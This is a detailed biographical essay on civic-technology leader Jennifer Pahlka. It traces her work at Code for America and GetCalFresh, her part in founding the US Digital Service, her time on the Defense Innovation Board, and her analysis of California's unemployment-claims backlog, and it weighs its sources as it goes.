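# Jennifer Pahlka: a professional biography, from Code for America to the White House and the Recoding America Fund

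## From technology conferences to Code for America

Jennifer Pahlka (born 1969) founded Code for America, a nonprofit that brings software designers and engineers into American public services. She later worked in the White House and now writes and advises on government reform. People who work on AI policy cite her because AI rules and government uses of AI depend on agencies that can carry them out. She has spent more than fifteen years working on why agencies so often cannot.

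Pahlka helped build the field of civic technology, which uses software, design and data skills to improve public services, often through outsiders working with government. Her later work describes the aim more broadly as state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. For example, a legislature can fund food aid, but eligible families will still go without it if they can't complete the application form. Much of her argument concerns procurement, the rules and process by which government buys goods and services, including software. In a 2012 interview with Mother Jones, *Can Code for America Save Our Broke Cities?*, she accepted that these rules protect public money from fraud and corruption, but said that many of them addressed the problems of an earlier time and now did damage of their own. In *Make Government Work Better for All*, a talk at Stanford, Pahlka (2015) listed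 what a new firm needs to get a federal software contract: staff who know the compliance rules, in many cases several years in business, and a record of earlier government contracts. One contractor she knew had to certify every year that his bathrooms were properly labeled.

### Games and web conferences

Pahlka earned a degree in American Studies from Yale in 1991. Her first job was at a child welfare agency, which she left because the work was too hard on her emotionally, she recalled in McKinsey's *Delivering services to the public—digitally—with Jennifer Pahlka*. When she later came to work with government, she thought back to that agency and to how much depends on good technology when a child cannot safely stay at home. According to *Jennifer Pahlka*, a profile by Ashoka, a network that supports social entrepreneurs, she then travelled, returned to the San Francisco Bay Area needing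 a job, and found one in video games.

The Guardian's *Find out more about Code for America and Jennifer Pahlka* lists Pahlka as director and publisher of the Game Group at CMP Media, a trade publisher, from 1995 to 2003. The group ran the Game Developers Conference, Game Developer magazine and the website Gamasutra. In 2005 she joined Tim O'Reilly's team to work on the Web 2.0 conferences. O'Reilly is a technology publisher whom she later married and who also sat on Code for America's board. "Web 2.0" was the term used at the time for sites such as Facebook and Twitter, where users supply much of the content. She was co-chair and general manager of the conferences until 2009, and helped to run the offshoot Gov 2.0 events, which applied the same ideas to government.

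She was not a programmer, and she mostly learned a way of working from these jobs. Game studios release an early version, watch what players do with it, and revise it repeatedly. Ashoka traces her liking for that cycle to her years in games. It also credits those years with a skill that mattered as much later on, bringing scattered professionals together until they thought of themselves as a group. Through Web 2.0, she came to think that government was the natural home for the participatory web because it is supposed to belong to the people who use it.

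### The fellowship

Sources date Code for America's founding to 2009 or 2010, and either year is defensible. According to Shareable, Pahlka was thinking mainly about federal government in 2009 when Andrew Greenhill, chief of staff to the mayor of Tucson, Arizona, turned her attention to cities. Greenhill wanted to know why the developers at her conferences could not build something for Tucson. He had served in Teach For America, which places graduates in schools that are short of teachers, and the two imagined a similar programme for technology. The organisation started in September 2009, and by the end of the year it had one employee and a $10,000 planning grant from the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group. The Guardian dates her post as executive director from 2010, when Code for America began recruiting. The first fellows started work at the beginning of 2011.

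The first year had 19 fellows, chosen from 364 applicants. Ashoka lists three host cities, Boston, Philadelphia and Seattle; Mother Jones reports four, and Washington, D.C. was on the original list. In the second year, 550 people applied for 26 places, and 20 cities competed for eight teams. Fellows were programmers, designers and project managers with an average age of about 29. Some were on leave from Google, Apple or Microsoft, and fellows received a stipend of about $30,000.

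A fellowship lasted eleven months. Fellows spent the first month together in San Francisco. Teams of three to five then moved to their cities for a month and interviewed 150 or more city employees to learn what was wrong and who inside city hall wanted to fix it. They built their software back in San Francisco, with frequent trips to the city. The host government paid a participation fee and received a custom web application that other cities could also use. Code for America's *What We Can Do for Your City* (2017) advertised the fee as far below a commercial vendor's price, but it could still be substantial. San Francisco paid $255,000 in 2013 for fellows on 15-month terms, according to a New York Times Magazine extract posted by SF-Marin Food Bank.

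Most of the money came from elsewhere. Google gave $1.5 million in December 2011. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, committed $1 million a year for three years, and the Knight Foundation was another large donor. Within about three years of the Sunlight grant, the annual budget had reached $5 million.

The first cohort produced 21 apps, and the one Pahlka has talked about most often was built for Boston. The city had changed its rules so that more children could walk to school, but it explained the change in a long brochure in tiny type, and parents could not tell which schools their own child was eligible for. In two or three months, a fellow built DiscoverBPS, a site where parents entered their home address, the child's grade and the schools of any siblings, and got a map of their choices. City staff told the fellows that normal procurement would have taken at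 least two years and $2 million.

That comparison helped the young organisation considerably, but it deserves some caution. Nobody put the project out to bid, so the figure is an estimate by officials who were pleased with the result. The estimate also varies between accounts. Civil Beat's *Tech Savvy Leaders Push Honolulu Toward Gov 2.0* (2012) gives $2 million, while Mother Jones gave a million dollars and "at least a year, probably two" the same year. The difference in time is more believable than the difference in cost, and Pahlka herself emphasised it more, since a mayor cannot tell parents in the middle of enrolment to come back in two years.

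Other projects spread to new cities. Adopt-a-Hydrant let Boston residents take responsibility for digging a fire hydrant out of the snow. Honolulu wanted it for tsunami sirens, because thieves kept stealing the batteries and the city did not know which sirens worked. By 2012 nine cities were considering versions for things such as storm drains and trees.

Adopt-a-Hydrant illustrates the case Pahlka made in her TED talk of February 2012. She argued that people would not be able to reinvent government unless they also reinvented citizenship, and she asked whether the public meant to be only a crowd of voices or also a crowd of hands. She also contrasted government as a vending machine with government as a platform. A vending machine takes a citizen's coins and gives out a service, and when the service sticks, all the citizen can do is shake the machine. A platform, like Apple's app store, sets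 some rules and lets other people build on it.

Honolulu gave the idea a fuller trial the same year. City staff and residents begged the fellows to repair the municipal website, but it had tens of thousands of pages, too many for three people to rewrite in a year. So the fellows read the search logs, found that people searched most for driver's licences, and wrote short, plain answers to the ten most common searches. For the next 70, they held a "writeathon" on a Saturday afternoon. About 60 residents and officials came, wrote the answers and had city hall check them. By 2015 about a dozen cities had a version of the site.

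### From apps to benefits

Over the next few years, the organisation's work came to centre on claims for benefits such as food aid. Volunteers who can write a web page or dig out a hydrant cannot decide such claims.

Part of the reason was that small apps tended not to last. Ashoka observed that civic hackers had good ideas but were not entrepreneurs, and often left their projects "partly-built" instead of launching them. In WHYY's *Building better cities one application at a time*, a practitioner described a feeling in the field that charging for civic technology spoiled its spirit, but argued that the technology could not grow without charging. Pahlka cheerfully told her Stanford audience that her teams did projects without permission and threw them "over the wall" to the city. In its early years, Code for America judged success by whether a city had created a post such as director of innovation,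 collaborated with another city, worked with local programmers and released data, none of which would have shown whether anyone still used an app two years later.

Code for America tried several ways to keep projects going after the fellows went home. In 2012 it set up an accelerator that gave young companies $25,000 each and access to investors, so that cities would have a firm to sign a service contract with; 235 companies applied. Some fellows also turned their own projects into companies, including the team behind OpenCounter, which guides small businesses in Santa Cruz through their permits. Volunteer chapters called brigades, also begun in 2012, gave projects a group of local people. The approach that lasted was to keep a paid team on one service for years, and to choose a service important enough to justify it.

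### GetCalFresh

The service was food aid through the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps. California calls the program CalFresh, and its counties run it. Under San Francisco's 2013 contract, the fellows were to build a web tool to help the city's poorest residents get benefits. Officials pointed them to "churn", in which people enrolled, dropped off the rolls within weeks and had to start again.

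The fellows signed up for CalFresh to see why. They received pages of nearly unreadable letters, with a demand for a document somewhere in one of them. Anyone who missed it lost the benefit, and often found out when their card failed at the supermarket till. Websites and translated letters made little difference. Text messages worked better, although the team had to phone people for their mobile numbers because the application had never asked for them. Pahlka says about 40 percent of those who got a warning text called the office and kept their benefits, but she gives no figure for similar people who got no text.

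In 2014 Dave Guarino, who had finished his own Code for America fellowship, teamed up with Jake Solomon and Alan Williams, one of whom had already worked on CalFresh, and the three turned to the application itself. Code for America's *Success is measured in the people we serve* described about 200 questions over some 50 screens, with no way to save progress or go back a page. One question asked whether anyone in the household had been found guilty of trading benefits for guns, ammunition or explosives. Pahlka attributed this to the designers having started from the policies they had to comply with rather than from the person filling in the application.

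In *How to Make a Great Government Website*, Guarino explained how the team built the replacement. Federal rules require an agency to accept an application that has only a name, an address, a signature and a date, so the team started with those. They took this bare form to San Francisco's CalFresh office and asked what else caseworkers needed. Caseworkers needed only a few more answers, such as a phone number and a little about the other people in the household. Proper integration with county systems would have taken years, so the team's software instead opened the county's existing online form in a web browser and filled it in as a person would. Where a county did not accept documents online, the team faxed them, and Guarino sometimes delivered papers by bicycle. Applicants also got text messages about their upcoming interview and help working out which documents to send.

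GetCalFresh worked on a phone and took under 10 minutes to complete, while the old application needed a computer and took about 45 minutes (Kwon, 2025, *She co-founded the office that became DOGE. Now, she sees ‘irresponsible transformation’*). GetCalFresh helped about 3,500 applicants in its first year. By 2019 it covered every county in California and handled almost 6,000 applications in a single day.

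Pahlka's lesson from this, in Government Technology's *The Bear Really Is Hugging the Whole State*, was that nobody in government had asked for the service and the three founders had not waited for permission. That is true of the product, but San Francisco had identified the problem and paid Code for America to work on it, and the city's CalFresh office helped decide what went on the form.

### Did more people get food aid?

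At its peak, GetCalFresh took in 70 percent of California's online SNAP applications and half of all SNAP applications in the state. Code for America's *2025 Impact Report* credits it with 6.2 million approved applications and $12.8 billion in benefits, though many of those applicants would have applied some other way if the site had not existed. Code for America's *Simplifying California’s Online Application for Food Benefits* reports that take-up, the share of eligible Californians who receive SNAP, rose from 66 percent in 2014 to 81 percent in 2022.

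GetCalFresh probably contributed to that rise, but the numbers don't show how much. Over the same years, California opened CalFresh to people on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, and the pandemic increased both need and payments. Guarino distrusts the rate because it divides a count from official records by an estimate from a census survey. He prefers to look at procedural denials, in which an agency turns someone down for missing a step rather than for being ineligible.

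There is good evidence that many applicants were denied for procedural reasons. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) examined seven months of GetCalFresh applications in Los Angeles County in 2018 and 2019. The county approved 44 percent. It rejected one in three because the applicant missed the compulsory interview with a caseworker, and 6.5 percent because the applicant did not qualify. The county scheduled the interviews without asking applicants when they were available and notified them by post.

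The researchers, two of whom worked at Code for America, then ran an experiment with 65,000 applicants. Everyone got an interview slot as usual, but a randomly chosen group was also told they could call a county line to do the interview whenever it suited them. Approvals within the 30-day limit rose by 6.2 percentage points, and approvals within five days doubled from 14 to 28 percent. The gap later narrowed as other applicants tried again, but after five months the group with the flexible option was still 2.2 points more likely to have received food aid, although only half of them ever called the line.

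All 65,000 people had already applied through GetCalFresh, so the experiment measures the effect of the interview, not of the short form. It does show that a better form is not enough by itself, because people finished the application in ten minutes and then lost the benefit over a phone call. Redesigning the website could not fix that unless the county changed its own procedure.

GetCalFresh closed in 2025. According to *GetCalFresh sunset*, a summary by Legal Services of Northern California (LSNC), the state's reason was that its own site, BenefitsCal, was now fully working. GetCalFresh had more than ten years of upkeep and then a planned handover to government, which is about as good an answer as the field has produced to the charge that civic apps die of neglect. But the handover may have sacrificed some of the team's speed in testing small fixes, which a participant in the handover said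 in Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder* would be among the hardest things to replace.

Pahlka ran Code for America for about ten years, with a leave of absence for a White House post in 2013–2014. She stepped down as executive director on 31 January 2020 and left the board in April 2023. The fellowship has ended, and the organisation stopped supporting the brigades in January 2023. It now works mainly with states on benefits. Code for America (2026) announced AI tools, built with Anthropic, to help SNAP caseworkers look up policy. *Code for America and State of Maryland Partner to Streamline Medicaid Eligibility* (Wolf, 2026) describes a project to prepare Maryland's public health insurance for stricter federal rules.

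## The White House year and the founding of the US Digital Service

In 2013 Todd Park, the second US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), asked Pahlka to come to Washington for a year to help run the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme modelled on Code for America's fellowship. Pahlka told her Stanford audience that before accepting, she told Park that the government was spending enormous sums on technology that often did not work, which was a bigger problem than a shortage of talented outsiders. Britain had begun to solve that problem with a central team, the Government Digital Service (GDS). She wanted to work on an American version during her year, and Park agreed.

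She announced the move in *My Own Fellowship Year*, a post on GovLoop, a website for public servants. After three years at Code for America, she believed that outsiders could make a difference but that lasting change came from people inside government, and she wanted to know what their jobs were like. Bob Sofman and Abhi Nemani led Code for America until she returned a year later, as she had promised.

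### What a Deputy CTO could do

Her full title was Deputy CTO for government innovation, a post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. She could recruit people, bring officials together and argue for an idea, but she could not give orders to the agencies, which bought and ran their own technology. The White House office with real power over them was the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and oversees agency spending. The federal Chief Information Officer (CIO), Steven VanRoekel, worked there.

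Even Park had little control over big projects. The House Science Committee's minority staff, in *The View from “80,000 Feet”* (2014), concluded that he played a very limited part in the health insurance website HealthCare.gov before its launch. Others brought him questions about the project, and he forwarded many of them to the managers in charge. The minority staff were Democrats with a reason to protect an Obama appointee, but their description fits the job. To leave a permanent team behind, Pahlka needed OMB to adopt it and Congress to fund it.

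### The Presidential Innovation Fellows

Park and a deputy, John Paul Farmer, had started the Fellows programme in 2012. They wanted to place technologists in agencies, one or two to a project, with six months to finish it, as Newmyer explained in *Can a tech strike force fix Washington?* (2014). Nearly 700 people applied for the first round, and the White House chose 18. After half a week of training alongside the civil servants they would work with, the fellows started on projects such as giving patients online access to their medical records and helping aid workers in Afghanistan make payments by mobile phone. Pahlka managed the second round and organised the third.

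The first Fellows discovered that a working prototype was not enough. Greg Gershman built one for MyUSA, which was meant to make it easier to deal with the federal government online, but two years later it was still unused. Part of the reason was the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress meant the law to spare the public from too many requests for information, but it also obstructed small tests that ask users for their opinions. Another Fellow, Clay Johnson, developed an online bidding process for technology contracts and blamed the same law, among other rules, for agencies' failure to adopt it widely. The process was supposed to save $24 billion a year, which looks optimistic, since that was about 30 percent of all federal IT spending. Fellows could not change a statute in six months, and this was a good argument for the longer-lived team that Pahlka had in mind.

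### What GDS did

Mike Bracken, formerly head of digital at The Guardian, ran GDS. His team began with publishing, the easier half of the work. They threw out most of the content on the British government's websites, rewrote the rest in plain language and put it on a single site, GOV.UK. Then they moved on to transactions, such as applying for carer's allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone ill or disabled. Pahlka told Park that publishing on GOV.UK cost about a sixth as much as before and reached far more people.

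She credited the team's success mostly to its design principles. The first is to start with needs, which a footnote specifies as user needs, not government needs. Washington could copy principles like that, along with the practice of hiring experienced designers and engineers into the centre of government.

GDS's authority was much harder to copy. Bracken's team had enough authority to gather departments' pages onto one site, whereas Pahlka and her colleagues thought the US federal government had about 30,000 websites. After her White House year, she told an audience that the American unit still had much less influence than GDS, according to The Register's *What should America turn to for web advice?* She added that Britain's top-down approach seemed to have worked, but that a bottom-up one suited American culture better.

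### HealthCare.gov

Other people in Washington had similar ideas. In *Our mission*, the U.S. Digital Service traced the idea of such a team to 2012, and experiments with new ways of hiring and working to 2008. Pahlka spent several months of 2013 preparing her version. In 2015 she recalled that people were excited about it. In 2026, in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, she said it had been moving "very, very slowly".

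HealthCare.gov, the website for buying insurance under Obama's main domestic reform, the Affordable Care Act, opened on 1 October 2013 and failed. It served eight people on the first day, according to an interviewer for Statecraft. Newmyer blamed contracting rules that favoured established firms over newer ones, and said the established firms then skipped the kind of testing the Fellows had learned to do. Pahlka added that the many subcontractors had no way to communicate with one another. Her own project stopped when Obama asked Park, her boss, to organise a rescue.

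The rescue began in earnest on Friday 18 October, when a small group met at 7:15 a.m. by the entrance to the West Wing. Smith, who was one of them, listed the members in *The 10 Year Anniversary of the HealthCare.gov Rescue* (2023): Park, Gershman, Smith himself and three others, with Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer, joining later that day by speakerphone. Pahlka is not on the list, but Park called on two current and two former Fellows from her programme.

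Dickerson came to lead the repair of the existing site, so that it would last through the enrolment period. He was a subcontractor to a subcontractor, paid by the hour, and he told Pahlka that he had once worked 20 hours a day for 100 days. Another team of about 12 people rebuilt the site in three months. Pahlka liked to compare this team with the several thousand people and roughly $600 million behind the original, though the second team could see what the first had got wrong.

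Pahlka worked late in the same offices and got to know the rescuers well. One night she asked why they were driving back to the operations centre in Maryland at two in the morning. They told her the site was busy then with people on cheap phones, who would get a couple of steps further through the application, save it and come back the next night. She concluded from this that good engineers will come to government if the work matters enough, and that a government unable to build a website could lose a law it had already passed.

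In the 2026 interview, Pahlka said she did not think the US Digital Service (USDS) would have happened without the crisis. Nobody can test that, but she had no obvious motive to exaggerate the crisis's role, since doing so makes her own persuasion look less important.

### From plan to launch

By the spring of 2014, the plan was based in VanRoekel's office. In *Statement of Steven VanRoekel* (2014), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 7 May, he said OMB would pilot a "Digital Service" with existing money that year and expand it in 2015. The administration was asking for $20 million for a fund that would support the service, other IT oversight and some cybersecurity work. The federal government spent about $80 billion a year on IT. Hiring was one difficulty, because the government took more than 100 days on average to fill an IT job, compared with one or two weeks at leading companies.

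Later that month, VanRoekel said in FCW's *VanRoekel bullish on OMB digital service's potential* (2014) that he was hoping for 25 people and still waiting for Congress. They would go into an agency, identify the skills it lacked and make a plan, as people from private technology companies had already done in trial runs. The agency could then fill the gap with an existing employee, a contractor or staff from 18F. VanRoekel did not intend the team to build software, because OMB was not good at that and he did not want to upset its culture.

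18F, named after its street address in Washington, was a new team at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's buying and office space. It had started that March, and it built software. More than half of the second-round Fellows, the group Pahlka had managed, stayed in government by joining 18F. A trainer told Lawfare that Pahlka had brought him in to teach the Fellows for a day or two, and that he met many of 18F's creators there. 18F was supposed to recover its costs, while USDS was funded by Congress and had White House backing. The two are easy to confuse because they hired similar people and often shared methods.

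Pahlka also worked with OMB's procurement office on the TechFAR Handbook, a guide to buying software in short cycles under the existing Federal Acquisition Regulation. The regulation, which governs federal buying, ran to 2,800 pages by her count, and officials tended to read it as forbidding any software project that changed course along the way. The handbook was useful because it gave cautious contracting officers official guidance to cite.

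FedScoop (2014) reported that Pahlka left on 30 May 2014, a year after her appointment. USDS launched on 11 August with Dickerson as its Administrator, a post that also made him a deputy to the federal CIO. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) presented the unit as a continuation of the approach that had saved HealthCare.gov. The White House released TechFAR and a Digital Services Playbook with the announcement. The playbook listed 13 recommended practices and, like GDS's principles, began with understanding what people need.

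### Who founded it

Accounts differ on Pahlka's role in founding USDS. Her biographies at Code for America and the National Academy of Public Administration credit her with founding it. Stanford's RegLab, where she is a fellow, says she "helped found" it, and Kwon's headline calls her a co-founder. The host of a Niskanen Center podcast introduced her as the person who came up with the idea.

Some accounts of the founding of USDS leave Pahlka out. Schulte (2018), in the International Journal of Communication, named Park, Dickerson and Haley Van Dyck, an Obama staffer, as the people behind the new unit. NationSwell also described Van Dyck as a co-founder. USDS credited President Obama, as White House units usually do when describing their origins.

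The fullest record is an oral history by Emily Tavoulareas and Kathy Pham, two early members of USDS. It covers 2009 to 2015 and contains nearly 50 interviews, including one with Pahlka. The Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service* summarises the project, emphasising the years of groundwork before HealthCare.gov and the many founders and early leaders. Pham has recalled the same history. USDS had about 12 people when she arrived from Google, and in a U.S. Digital Service profile she named nine colleagues, including Van Dyck and Tavoulareas, who had been connecting technology and government for some time. The Digital Government Hub's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025) still calls the HealthCare.gov rescue pivotal to the launch of USDS, so the oral history does not contradict Pahlka on that point.

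"Helped found" is the fairest description of Pahlka's role. She brought the GDS model to Park before HealthCare.gov failed, worked on the plan from inside the White House and contributed to the procurement guide. But VanRoekel's office housed the unit and sought its funding, Dickerson led it, and Pahlka left ten weeks before it opened. Most of the detail about her part comes from Pahlka herself, though she has described it more carefully than some of her biographers have. In the 2026 interview she volunteered that she had not been on the HealthCare.gov rescue team, that she was setting up USDS at the time, and that "we retroactively claimed credit for it".

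### What USDS achieved

The first plan for the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) was to hire ten people for three priorities: immigration, veterans' benefits and HealthCare.gov. By March 2015 it had 41 staff and OMB expected 71 more, according to Nextgov's *Donovan to Congress* (2015). In its *2016 Report to Congress*, USDS reported that it had recruited more than 200 people since it began, all on fixed terms, and had a budget of $14 million for the year. Its projects had expanded to include student aid, visas, tax accounts and defence travel. USDS chose projects based first on what would do the most good for the most people in the greatest need.

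A project usually began with a "discovery sprint" of about two weeks, in which a small team watched how a service worked and talked to the people who ran and used it before recommending anything. In *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, Tavoulareas and Pham described the method to Moynihan and said the technology was more often than not the easy part.

The recruiting drew some criticism. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates technology companies, counted at least 13 former Google employees among the early staff and pointed out that people on short tours could return to their old firms. USDS wanted people to move between industry and government in this way.

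Government Executive (2024) reported that USDS had helped the Social Security Administration save over $280 million in infrastructure costs for its website and cut waits on its phone line from 42 minutes to under 12. OMB, USDS's parent agency, supplied the waiting times, which don't show how much of the improvement Social Security would have made without USDS.

The record of USDS as a whole is harder to judge. In *Digital Service Programs* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 USDS projects at 11 agencies. Of the 13 project managers it surveyed, nine were satisfied and four did not reply. But USDS had set performance measures for only one of its goals. GAO recommended that it set outcome-based goals with targets and measure its results against them, advice that GAO also gave to 18F, which followed it. USDS answered that it preferred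 to report on the success of individual projects, and in May 2024 OMB still said it would do nothing more about the recommendation.

That gap is awkward for a unit whose founders wanted government to care about results. Project reports can show that a team was useful where it went, but not whether it went to the right places or whether agencies got better at buying software after it left.

### The DOGE takeover

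On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that turned USDS into the US DOGE Service, as Tavoulareas recounted in *DOGE Understands Something the US Policy Establishment Does Not* (2025). The order gave the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort, an existing White House unit and kept the unit's initials.

Tavoulareas told Moynihan that both versions of the service began from the belief that government was failing to deliver what it had promised the public. The old USDS existed to improve services and treated technology as a means to that end, while the order gave the new one the goals of efficiency, lower costs and more modern software. The new unit hired mainly engineers, whereas the old one had also relied on designers and product managers. It also became a separate part of the president's office, outside OMB, a standing that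 some USDS staff had wanted during Obama's second term.

On 25 February 2025, 21 of the renamed service's staff resigned, Fortune (2025) reported. GSA closed 18F within days.

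## The Defense Innovation Board and California's unemployment backlog

In July 2016, while still running Code for America, Pahlka joined the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that Secretary of Defense Ash Carter had created that March to advise the Pentagon on technology and practice. According to DoD News' *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), Carter added nine members on 26 July, including Pahlka, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, led the 15-member board. Like Pahlka in her White House post, the board could recommend changes but not order them.

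She stayed on under President Trump and co-chaired the subcommittee on workforce, behaviour and culture. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020), she was still a voting member on 15 September 2020, just over four years after her appointment, and presented a proposal that day to let the Pentagon's digital staff work remotely.

### Software is never done

The board's best-known work from those years is a study of how the Pentagon buys and builds software. Congress ordered it in the defence authorisation act for 2018, and it took about eighteen months. Michael McQuade, a former United Technologies executive, and Richard Murray, a scientist at Caltech, co-chaired the study, and Pahlka was one of four other members. The co-chairs thanked the four together, without saying what each had contributed.

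McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019) admitted in *Software Is Never Done* that little of their advice was new. They wrote that another Pentagon panel had "pretty much said it all" in 1987, and they devoted a chapter to 37 years of earlier reports and why those reports had led to so little change. To make their own report more likely to be acted on, they published early drafts as short papers, argued about them with officials and contractors, and attached draft legislation to the final version.

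The Defense Innovation Board complained mainly that the Pentagon treated software much like hardware. An aircraft can go from design to production to upkeep in that order, but software has to keep changing because its users' needs and the threats against it change. The board wanted managers to judge a software programme first by how quickly it could get a working update to its users. It also wanted a proper career track for the military and civilian staff who write software.

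In practice, this means spending money differently. In her testimony to a Senate committee, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, Pahlka (2024) compared two models. In the project model, a few officials write requirements and choose a contractor, whose large team builds everything, and users try it near the end. Most of the team then leaves, and a small crew maintains the software with money from a separate budget. In the product model, a small team studies the problem, tests the riskiest parts first and adds people as it learns what it needs. Contractors still do much of the work, but a core team inside government directs them, and most people stay after the launch. Pahlka quoted Guarino: "Google didn't lay everyone off after they put up search."

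She told the senators that her graphs of the two models were fictional but representative. The staff numbers below are also hypothetical and follow the same pattern over ten years.

| Year | Project model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 people write requirements | 5 people study users and test ideas |
| 2 | 5 people choose a contractor | 15 people build a first version |
| 3–4 | 60 people build the system | 25 people extend it |
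| 5–7 | 5 people maintain it | 25 people keep improving it |
| 8–9 | 60 people build a replacement | 25 people keep improving it |
| 10 | 5 people maintain the replacement | 25 people keep improving it |
| Total | 270 person-years | 220 person-years |

From year 5 to year 7 the project model looks cheaper, and a budget office is most likely to favor it then. The replacement in year 8 makes it more expensive than the other model. But if the first system lasted all ten years, the project model would need only 160 person-years, far fewer than the other model. The cost argument therefore depends on how often government software needs rescuing or replacing. Pahlka believes it nearly always does, but she assumes this in her graphs, so they cannot prove it. Apart from cost, she also argues that the other model gives people a working service in the meantime.

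### What the Pentagon adopted

The board recommended a separate acquisition pathway and a new funding category for software. GAO found that by 2023 the Pentagon had at least partly carried out all 17 recommendations from this board and the older Defense Science Board. The Pentagon had substantially carried out two of the Defense Innovation Board's recommendations by streamlining software acquisition and testing the new kind of funding.

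In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every part of the department to make the software pathway its preferred route for both weapons and business systems, according to George Mason University's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025). The idea had lasted through two changes of president, which is unusual in this field.

The Pentagon's practice has changed less than its policy. ExecutiveGov reported GAO's finding that the Pentagon required Agile methods (short cycles of work with regular feedback from users) only from programmes on the software pathway. Weapons programmes outside it did not have to involve users. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) concluded that the department still struggled to deliver new technologies quickly and within budget. That conclusion covers weapons in general, so it doesn't show whether the software pathway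 works.

### The AI principles

The board also wrote ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI. According to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*, it spent 15 months producing five principles and 12 recommendations. It voted on them at a public meeting on 31 October 2019.

Pahlka's documented part in the principles is small. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list her among the voting members present and name her as one of seven people who debated the "off switch question". She then supported the principles, which passed with all in favour, but the minutes don't indicate that she wrote them. McQuade led the project, which belonged to the science and technology subcommittee, not Pahlka's. At the same meeting, Pahlka led two items on staffing, one of them about preparing the Pentagon's workforce for AI.

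### The strike team

In March 2020, two months after leaving Code for America, Pahlka co-founded US Digital Response, a volunteer group that gives governments free help with technology. The group soon began working on unemployment benefits. New claims nationwide had risen from about 225,000 a week in March 2019 to 6.9 million in one week a year later, according to Route Fifty's *California’s Unemployment Backlog Grew to Over 1 Million Applications*. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays the state's unemployment benefits, had begun 2020 with enough staff for an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent.

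On 29 July Governor Gavin Newsom asked Pahlka and Yolanda Richardson, the state's Secretary of Government Operations, to lead a "strike team" that would find out what had gone wrong at EDD and how to fix it. They had 45 days. Their team included Guarino and other state technology officials, as well as Dickerson, formerly of USDS.

For six weeks the team interviewed staff at every level, extracted data from EDD's computer systems and watched people process claims. At one office with a main phone line for claimants, they saw staff take four live calls in 90 minutes. They weighed samples of the unopened post and estimated that each field office had about 450 pounds of it. They also found that the scanner for identity documents could not pick up red, the colour California uses for the date of birth on driving licences. Clerks were copying the dates onto each document by hand, and at least one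 had swapped a 1 and a 7. EDD had fixed the scanner by the time the team reported.

### Why the backlog grew

In *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations*, a 103-page report dated 16 September, Richardson and Pahlka (2020) described the backlog as a problem of claims reaching staff faster than staff could process them. EDD's old computers handled claims surprisingly well when they could process them automatically. But in the week ending 22 August, about 60,000 new online claims arrived each day, and the system sent 40 percent of them, about 24,000, to staff. EDD had never processed more than 2,400 manual claims a day in 2019 or 2020.

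Many of the reasons for diverting a claim were trivial. The system could flag an applicant for giving a middle initial that was missing from Social Security records, and staff had to shorten addresses that were too long for the database. Questions about the applicant's identity accounted for 78 percent of the diverted claims.

These identity checks caught very few impostors. From May to July, EDD reviewed 183,167 cases in its identity database and decided that 804 of the applicants, or 0.44 percent, were impostors (the report mistakenly gives .04). Richardson and Pahlka halved the rate because the state appeals board had overturned 53 percent of the identity decisions that people appealed. That adjustment is doubtful, since an impostor has less reason to appeal than an honest person does. Even the higher rate is low for a process that kept more than a million people waiting.

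Criminals with a stolen Social Security number could often pass the automatic checks, so their claims never reached manual review. Of the people who were checked manually, 56,256 sent documents that were not on EDD's confusing list, and EDD disqualified 11,404 of them for it. Others received a letter listing their benefit as $0, because EDD hid the amount until it had confirmed their identity.

EDD had tried to clear the backlog by hiring. By October it had taken on more than 5,000 people, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at the Employment Development Department During COVID-19* (2020). To process claims, they had to master an 800-page training manual, which took about six months. Pahlka later made the size and complexity of the rules a theme of her book. Experienced staff had to stop processing claims to teach the newcomers, some of them in remote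 classes of 180. Recalculating a benefit after an identity check now took two to five times as long as it had in January. The team found that 515 people newly assigned to that job had no work they were qualified to do.

The phone line had the same problem. EDD staffed it from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. with 1,561 agents, most of them new, but they could not change a claim. In the first week of August, they answered 167,443 calls and resolved at most 1.4 percent, nearly all of which were password resets. EDD had been reporting the number of calls it answered, which kept rising.

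### How many more people?

Richardson and Pahlka estimated that the backlog was growing by at least 10,000 claims a day and that an experienced processor could work through 24 a day. At those rates, keeping the backlog level would have taken about 417 more experienced processors. The two figures are comparable because both cover only claims that need a person. Claims that the computer settles by itself never join the backlog.

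Still, 417 is a minimum. If the backlog grew by 10,000 every day of the week and processors worked five days, EDD would have needed about 583. The daily totals imply a wider gap. With 24,000 claims arriving for manual work each day and no more than 2,400 processed, the shortfall was nearly 22,000 a day, or the work of about 900 people. At 24 claims each, EDD's best daily output was the work of 100 processors. Even the lowest estimate would have required five times that capacity, and recruits needed six months to learn the job.

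The team focused on sending fewer claims to staff for manual processing. They also wanted experienced staff to return to their previous work, new staff to open mail and call claimants for missing details, and the backlog to be counted daily.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's lawmakers, agreed with the main causes and thought the recommendations logical. It blamed the backlog mainly on operations and less on old technology, and much the same had been true of food aid. This helps correct the usual story, which blames old government mainframes.

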